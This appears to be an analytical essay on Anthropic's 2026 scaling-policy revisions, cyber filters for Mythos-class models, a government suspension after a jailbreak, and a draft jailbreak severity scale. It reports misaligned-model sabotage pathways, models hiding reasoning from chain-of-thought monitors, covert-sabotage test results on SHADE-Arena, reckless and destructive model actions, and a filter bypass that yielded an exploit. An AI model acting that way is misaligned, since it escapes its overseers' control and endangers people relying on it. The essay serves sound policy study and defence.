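The policy used to be stricter about releases. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

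Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It still commits to delay in two situations, but both involve models capable enough to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

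For most releases, the policy now mainly requires publication. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report sets out the evidence and the protections, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Between reports, whenever Anthropic publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dates from February, when Opus 4.6 was the company's most capable model. Anthropic judged both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, and included the required discussion in their system cards.

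These rules distinguish public deployment from internal deployment. Releasing Mythos Preview to about 50 selected organisations fits neither category, but Anthropic applied the rule for public models to it.

The policy sets a threshold for each of four risks. The table summarizes them, with Anthropic's verdicts on the two models. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

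| Risk | Threshold | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Hard to tell if crossed; with protections, risk very low but not negligible | Same verdict |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Not crossed; risk low, with substantial uncertainty | Same verdict |
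| Misaligned models | Has enough access and skill, inside organisations that rely on it, for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Applies; risk very low, but higher than for earlier models | Applies; adds almost nothing to the risk from Mythos Preview |
| Automated research and development | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model | Not crossed |

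Doubling the pace of progress would take more than doubling each researcher's output, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In an informal poll, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Mythos Preview sped up their work, and the average was about fourfold. Anthropic had little faith in this number, which came from quick guesses by volunteers, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

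### No threshold for cyber capability

Version 3.1 has no equivalent threshold for hacking. Anthropic can add other threats to a Risk Report, but the policy requires it to cover only these four. The policy therefore did not require Anthropic to decide whether Mythos Preview's cyber skill was dangerous, or what protections were needed.

Hacking comes into the policy indirectly, as something a misaligned model might do on its own. In the February report, Anthropic listed inserting and exploiting software vulnerabilities among the ways a model could sabotage an organisation that relied on it. The company was more worried about this with Mythos Preview. It considered the model its best-aligned so far, but wrote that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable and skilled in cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted the model because of a different danger,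 that criminals could ask it for exploits.

Version 3.1 of the policy added a statement that its commitments do not stop Anthropic from taking other precautions, such as not deploying a model. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always had this freedom but that readers had found the earlier wording unclear. Anthropic could also have released Mythos Preview to everyone, or switched off Opus 4.7's cyber filters, without breaching a cyber threshold.

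In his review of the Opus 4.7 card, thezvi complained that Anthropic "still haven't updated to include cyber in the list of risk dimensions", even after Mythos. The complaint has some force. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that catastrophic risks remained low, but it also said it was withholding the model because of what attackers might do with it. Readers who looked only at the RSP conclusion would not learn why Anthropic withheld the model.

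Anthropic defends the short list on the general ground that the RSP should focus on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. It covers other concerns in documents such as its usage policy. Its legal compliance framework also sets a lower bar for catastrophe, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A severe cyberattack could meet that definition without threatening civilisation.

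This defence is harder to accept because Anthropic describes cyber risk in stronger terms elsewhere. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it chose organisations partly because a successful attack on them could be catastrophic. Simultaneous attacks on several such organisations might well destabilise global systems, which is one of the policy's examples of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. By then the company had revised the policy three times since announcing Mythos Preview and rewritten the threshold for novel weapons, so the omission of cyber looks more like a choice than an oversight.

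A cyber threshold might have changed less than its supporters hope. If Anthropic had modelled it on the threshold for known weapons, crossing it would have committed the company to maintain certain protections and report on them, but not necessarily to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic would also have decided for itself whether a model had crossed it, and the novel-weapons threshold shows how much discretion that gives the company. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help", because they made people more productive in general. It said this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording, which it did in May. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise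 have to recruit.

### The capability-frontier argument

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable model Anthropic has built, whether or not the public can use it. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic argued that the model fell between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in capability and did not advance this frontier. Since Anthropic had already judged the catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview to be low, it saw no reason to think a weaker model would raise them.

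Anthropic used this argument most directly for automated research, where it also noted that Opus 4.7 was far from replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. For novel weapons, it wrote that Opus 4.7 was weaker overall and fell short of the threshold for similar reasons. For misalignment, it used as its baseline the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its separate assessment of Mythos Preview from 7 April. thezvi accepted the basic logic that if Mythos Preview did not trigger the policy, Opus 4.7 presumably shouldn't either.

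Anthropic also did less testing because of this argument. It ran no separate staff survey on Opus 4.7 and used Mythos Preview's mistakes to illustrate what current models still get wrong. For biology, it did not repeat the uplift trials it had run on Mythos Preview, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Skipping these tests is sensible if Mythos Preview is an upper bound, but it makes the verdict on Opus 4.7 depend on how well Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview.

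That assessment also had weaknesses. Anthropic admitted that it discovered oversights late in the process, which could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring its written reasoning. In 7.8% of episodes, according to thezvi, training accidentally took written reasoning into account. A model trained this way might learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview does not help with this problem, because both models had it.

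A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at a particular dangerous task, as Opus 4.7 was on one biology test. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Opus 4.7 was the most reliable of all the models Anthropic had tested, succeeding for eight of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview had done worse than even Opus 4.6. The result stayed below Anthropic's threshold for concern, which was success for all ten pathogens.

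In addition to comparing Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked specialists to try to plan an attack with Opus 4.7's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model had reached the known-weapons threshold. For the novel-weapons threshold, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give it a 4. Two biology experts gave Opus 4.7 a 3, one gave it between 1 and 2, and the rest gave it a 2. By these criteria, which don't depend on Mythos Preview's capabilities, Opus 4.7 showed signs of reaching the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one.

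Limiting a model's capability also does not make it less likely to misbehave. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it wrote that Mythos Preview remained its best-aligned model, and thezvi reports that Opus 4.7 took reckless or destructive actions more often than Mythos Preview, though less often than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was therefore less able to do damage than Mythos Preview but in some ways more likely to try something it shouldn't. Anthropic ran a separate alignment assessment, which it needed to rule out a serious problem, and found that Opus 4.7 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.6.

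### From a restricted model to a public one

The comparison is weakest on the question of access. How much harm a model does depends on how many people can misuse it as well as on how much it helps each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted model gives an attacker a 1 in 100 chance of success and a weaker public model gives only 1 in 1,000. If two attackers get hold of the restricted model and 5,000 use the public one, the expected number of successful attacks is

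restricted model: 2 × 0.01 = 0.02

public model: 5,000 × 0.001 = 5

The weaker model does 250 times as much harm, so its being weaker than Mythos Preview is reassuring only if Mythos Preview's risk would have been acceptable with the same access.

Anthropic had already addressed novel weapons in April, when it wrote that the risk from Mythos Preview would remain low "even if we were to release the model for general availability". The conclusion about automated research is also fairly secure, because the threshold concerns the pace of AI development, and Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger model. For known weapons, Anthropic relied on Opus 4.7's filters for dangerous chemistry and biology, a program that paid outsiders to find ways around them, and measures against theft of the model. The conclusion about public release depends on these protections working, and Mythos Preview's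 restricted release provided little evidence of how they would hold up against a large number of users.

The argument that Opus 4.7 was safe to release because it was weaker than Mythos Preview would have failed for cyber. Anthropic had decided that Mythos Preview's cyber skill was too dangerous for general release, but a weaker model could still be too dangerous. A better comparison was with Opus 4.6, which was already public and scored about the same as Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests. The RSP did not cover cyber misuse, so Anthropic never had to show under the policy that Opus 4.7 was safe in this area, though its test results and filters would have provided most of what it needed to do so.

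### Two added pathways for misalignment

Misalignment was the only risk for which Anthropic explicitly revised its analysis because of public access. It wrote that Opus 4.7's public availability added two pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe: sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers and sabotaging decisions in major governments.

A misaligned model could do damage at another AI company or in a government without anyone asking it to. At the company, it could alter the results of safety research or plant flaws in code that helps train later models. The company might then release a dangerous model because the evidence made it look safe. In a government, it could slant its answers to steer a decision when officials ask it to analyse options or summarise intelligence.

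Both pathways had already appeared in the February report, when Anthropic assessed the publicly available Opus 4.6 and expected other frontier developers and major governments to use it. The company admitted that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how it used them itself. This matters because one of its main protections against sabotage was monitoring inside Anthropic, which doesn't cover use by other developers or governments.

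After considering the public pathways, Anthropic still rated overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". thezvi was unsure whether this rating covered Opus 4.7 alone or all of Anthropic's models, but he leaned towards the latter because the company referred to actions "by our models". If he is right, readers can't tell from the rating how much of the risk came from making Opus 4.7 public.

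The best evidence on both pathways comes from tests of whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing. In one of these tests, SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.7 succeeded undetected in 1.5% to 2% of attempts when it could think at length, compared with 3.8% to 4.2% for Mythos Preview and up to 1.5% for Opus 4.6. On another test, Opus 4.7 did worse than both. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7's ability to act covertly was roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.6, perhaps slightly better.

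This makes Opus 4.6 the more useful comparison for the added pathways. It was already public, so governments and AI companies could use it, and Anthropic had judged its sabotage risk very low. A new model with similar alignment and a similar ability to act covertly should not change that risk much. However, these tests measure what a model does under a monitor designed to catch it, and another organisation may have no such monitor.

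Restricting Mythos Preview did not fully close the first pathway either. Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, were Glasswing launch partners. The terms limited them to security work, which gives a misaligned model fewer chances to interfere with research. But a model that searches and repairs a company's code still has access to important systems.

Under a later version of the policy, Anthropic might not have had to publish this discussion. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it compared the new model with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, including in a system card. If that rule had applied in April, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April would have meant it did not have to publish a separate one for Opus 4.7 nine days later. The next regular Risk Report would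 still have covered Opus 4.7, but possibly only after months of public use.

The new rule avoids repetitive paperwork when a company releases models every few weeks. But it also means an analysis of a restricted model can substitute for an analysis of a public one, even though some risks arise only with public access. This weakness mattered less by July, because the card for Opus 5 compared the new model with Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable general-access model.

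### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, does have a formal category for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is one of three tracked categories in the April 2025 version, alongside biological and chemical capability and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out attacks at scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI commits to protecting such a model against theft, and to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.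 At that level, the commitments also apply during development.

By this standard, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have reached High, since it found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human help. Critical is more doubtful, because the model could not exploit some of the flaws it found. Opus 4.7 would have been borderline for High, because it was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

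A High rating would not have required OpenAI to restrict access to a model like Mythos Preview. The company could have released the model to everyone if it judged the safeguards good enough. It can reduce the risk by limiting access to trusted users or by blocking dangerous requests. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

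Both policies are voluntary, and each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. But OpenAI has committed to assessing cyber capability and having safeguards ready before it deploys a model rated High. Under the RSP, Anthropic has promised regular public analysis of four other risks but makes decisions about cyber misuse at its own discretion. In April it kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether, which was more cautious than OpenAI's framework would have required. Anthropic's customers and competitors could not have used the policy to predict that decision or to learn what would have to change before the company released a model of that kind.

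## From Opus 4.7 to the general release of Mythos-class models

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Three days later, a US government order took it offline for more than two weeks. By the end of November, Anthropic had released two more versions of Fable and then paused the general release of newer frontier models because its filters were not good enough for them.

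### One model with two sets of safeguards

The first step after Opus 4.7 was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May. With its safeguards off, it scored somewhat higher than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, but it still completed a Firefox exploit in fewer than one trial in ten. Like Opus 4.7, it was well below Mythos Preview in cyber capability and was released to the public with filters.

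Fable 5 broke with that pattern. Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, and launched it together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Glasswing members could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which performed as well or slightly better in most cases. Anthropic charged the same for both models, $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

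| | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Opus 4.7 | Fable 5 |
| Restricted model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| Source of the cyber gap | General ability, probably some training, and filters | Safeguards alone |
| What happens to a blocked request | The customer gets an error message | Opus 4.8 answers it |
| Most that a bypass of the filters can give | The skill of Opus 4.7 | The skill of Mythos 5 |

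Bypassing the filters on Opus 4.7 gave a user a model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use, but fully bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5 would give them the kind of help that Anthropic had refused to release in April.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service notifies the user. The same customer can therefore get Mythos-class help with a compiler and Opus-class help with a firewall. In April Anthropic had limited which organisations could use its best model, and from June it also limited the subjects the public could use it for. Opus 4.8's own cyber filters presumably still apply to these requests, since users could otherwise avoid them by going through Fable 5.

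Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. Most customers probably never ask about security or biology, so the figure must be much higher for people who work in those fields. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. The article also described a hidden restriction that at first made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to send those requests openly to Opus 4.8. Notice matters for security work too, because an engineer who is told that some code has no flaws needs to know which model checked it.

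Anthropic had tested the safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's protections. In over 1,000 hours, outside researchers competing for bounties found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An external partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

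This last test was fairly easy to pass, because a patient attacker can spread a task over many messages and invent new techniques. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief testing window. That result is probably a better guide to how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled team with months to work. Anthropic thought it was likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker first. To help with this, it began requiring that all customer data on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days.

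### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, apparently including Mythos Preview, which Glasswing members could use without any blocking.

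The US Commerce Department had used export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known time the US had used export-control powers in this way.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing member, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government acted after learning of the researchers'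 report.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not unlocked any capability specific to Mythos-class models and had involved only routine defensive work.

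These tests are good evidence that the incident did little harm, since an attacker had many easier ways to get the same results. They are weaker evidence that the filters work, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits on Fable 5, and here the filters let one through. The exploit was easy enough for Haiku, but Anthropic's account does not show that the filters would have stopped a harder one requested in the same way. Anthropic also had good reason to present the failure as minor.

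Anthropic objected to the government's standard as well as its evidence. It argued that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. It supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law, and based on technical facts.

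The objection is partly reasonable, because Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. But if only filters keep Mythos-level hacking capabilities from the public, and the developer expects those filters to fail occasionally, someone has to decide in advance which failures are tolerable, and nobody had done so by June.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

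It came back with a new classifier trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This made the product slightly worse for programmers in order to block something that eight other models could do.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the department had halted a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly. Anthropic had also worked with the US government to test the safeguards before launch. It now promised officials expanded early access to major new models and their filters, quick notice of significant jailbreaks,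 and computing power for the government's own tests.

### Four categories and a wider margin

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber filters should and should not stop. The list replaced the three categories used for Opus 4.7 with four.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
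| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, "high-uplift" vulnerability finding | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow in general, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

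Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the work in the prohibited category, such as testing whether an attack can get past security software. It blocks that work anyway because it judges that attackers would gain far more from it than defenders would.

Opus 4.7's rules had allowed all vulnerability detection. The new list separates out high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Fable 5's filters should block it. If many public models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it would hinder the software's maintainer but barely slow an attacker, who could use another model. But when Fable 5 is the only public model that can find a flaw, the filter may be all that keeps the flaw from an attacker without access to a Mythos model.

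The rule is sensible but hard to apply. A request to check a file for flaws reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or something as obscure as the OpenBSD bug, and nobody knows which until the model has looked. The classifiers can examine answers as well as requests, but they would then have to assess how hard the flaw was to find. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better bug-finder, because some flaws are then no longer high-uplift and Anthropic's filters should let more through.

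Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The invented example used earlier for Opus 4.7's filters also illustrates the drawback of widening the margin. In that example, customers send a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 3%.

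| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Malicious requests answered | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 |

The wider margin stops 40 more malicious requests and 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each extra malicious one. It is worth having only if a missed malicious request does more than 500 times as much damage as a mistaken block. That would be hard to argue for Opus 4.7, which added little to what attackers could already get. It is much more plausible for Fable 5, because a single miss could give someone a working exploit they could not have got elsewhere.

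The margin also lets the filters fail without necessarily causing harm. A minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless to begin with. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor. Amazon's fits that category awkwardly, because it involved writing an exploit, which belongs in the high-risk category and not in the margin. Anthropic's classification makes sense only if it judges jailbreaks by how much they add to what other models offer.

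The list describes how Anthropic wants the filters to behave, and they do not always behave that way. It counts taking malware apart as benign, yet in October the company made malware analysis one of the activities for which verified defenders could have blocks lifted. That suggests the filters were still stopping much of it. Anthropic did reduce false alarms in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which far fewer harmless requests set off the classifier.

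### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the June dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

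| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker models or existing tools can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
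| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs expert prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

The reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and adding scores suits such a scale. If each point stands for several times more risk, adding points amounts to multiplying the risks, just as adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them.

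If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the provisional level, for example when there is no quick fix or when one particular output is dangerous in itself, but they cannot lower it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

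Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show why the baseline matters. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, because in Anthropic's hypothetical no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

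By this reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would also have rated CJS-0 if Anthropic was right about what the other models could do. The scale would have focused both sides on that question, which they could have settled by testing, but it would not have required the government to accept the answer.

Its weakness is that the baseline depends on what every developer releases. Each new public model with strong hacking skills and poor safeguards lowers the rating of jailbreaks on all other models, even if those jailbreaks help an attacker as much as before. A company following the scale could then relax while the overall danger grew. The companies drafting the scale would also apply it, and they have a commercial interest in ratings that keep their models on sale.

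### Fable 5.2 and the pause in November

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, are one model with two sets of safeguards, the same arrangement as in June. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

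If both statements are right, the classifier itself must have improved, because narrowing the margin alone would let more malicious requests through. In the invented example, the wide margin blocks 30,960 requests. To block 55% fewer and still catch 990 malicious ones, the filter would have to cut its false alarm rate from 3% to about 1.3%. The number of blocks doesn't show whether Anthropic achieved this, because it includes both harmless and harmful requests.

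By then, the public Opus models had also become very capable at hacking when run without their safeguards. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7% and behind Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%. Opus 5.5 also scored between the two on CVE Rediscovery, another cyber test. In April, Anthropic's public model had less cyber skill than the one it was holding back, but by November even its second-best public model had more than a recent Mythos model. The safeguards therefore mattered almost as much for Opus customers as for Fable customers.

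In most applications, cyber requests that Fable 5.2's filters flag still fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, even though Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have since come out. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice on Fable 5.2's product page, but the obvious reason is that Opus 4.8 is much worse at hacking than its successors.

Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had delayed some launches, but in that passage Amodei did not name the models or say what the standard was.

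*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) treats the pause as part of a separate decision about training. It reports that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Unlike the training delay, which has a minimum length, the release pause depends on the classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

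Anthropic's satisfaction with Fable 5.2's filters on 9 November does not contradict its dissatisfaction three weeks later, because filters that are adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one. A more capable model does more damage each time a filter misses something, and it gives skilled attackers more reason to look for a way through. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, and Anthropic continued its research during the pause on releases.

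Because of the pause, Anthropic again had models that it would not release to the public until the filters were ready, much as it had described on 7 April. In April, however, it could test the filters on a model with weaker cyber capabilities, whereas by November the public models that used them were Mythos-class.

### What Anthropic learned from Opus 4.7

In April, Anthropic said that real-world use of Opus 4.7's safeguards would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. Fable 5 came out 54 days after Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has said little in its main announcements since then about what it learned from that use. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic recalled its April goal, wrote that it had spent the past few months improving the safeguards, and called the new classifiers an extension of earlier work, but it did not say what customers' use of Opus 4.7 had revealed. The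 redeployment post mentions Opus 4.7 only as one of the models that could write the same exploit as Fable 5.

The most useful results would be the share of harmless requests the filters blocked, the number of successful appeals, and the number of attackers who got past the filters. Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked cyber requests, so Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's first chance to collect these figures from customers of an Opus model. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic judged the filters ready for Fable 5 because of the trial or because of the separate tests it ran before launch.

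Some of the changes from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 look like lessons from the trial of safeguards on Opus 4.7. Customers had complained about blocks on harmless work, and Fable 5 passed such requests to another model, whereas Opus 4.7 had returned an error. Anthropic also extended its data retention requirement from members of its verification programme to all Fable 5 users. In the month before Fable 5's launch, when the trial had been running for only a few weeks, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. The trial may have convinced Anthropic that the filters needed far more work, but Fable 5's strength would have been reason enough to add staff.

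## Whether the restriction gave defenders a head start

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic said the defenders' head start had ended. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing had let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had models like Mythos Preview, but that "those models have now arrived". How useful the head start was depends on how long it lasted, how many flaws defenders found during it, and how many they fixed.

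The lead lasted between three weeks and a little over four months, depending on what counts as catching up. Defenders found thousands of serious flaws in that time, but outsiders can count only a few hundred fixes.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

OpenAI caught up first, at least on AISI's tests. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on a set of expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

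Glasswing members had the newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by that much almost one time in five, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which GPT-5.5 had failed to finish. AISI's shorter tasks did not show which model was stronger, because both solved nearly all of the longest ones.

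By late July the public models had closed that gap on The Last Ones too. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released models with private weights had finished the range. The best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an attacker would have had to bypass.

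Open-weight models don't have this obstacle. Anyone can download their weights, run them privately and train away their refusals, and the developer can't withdraw them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI described this gap as preparation time for defenders. The leading open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. At a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

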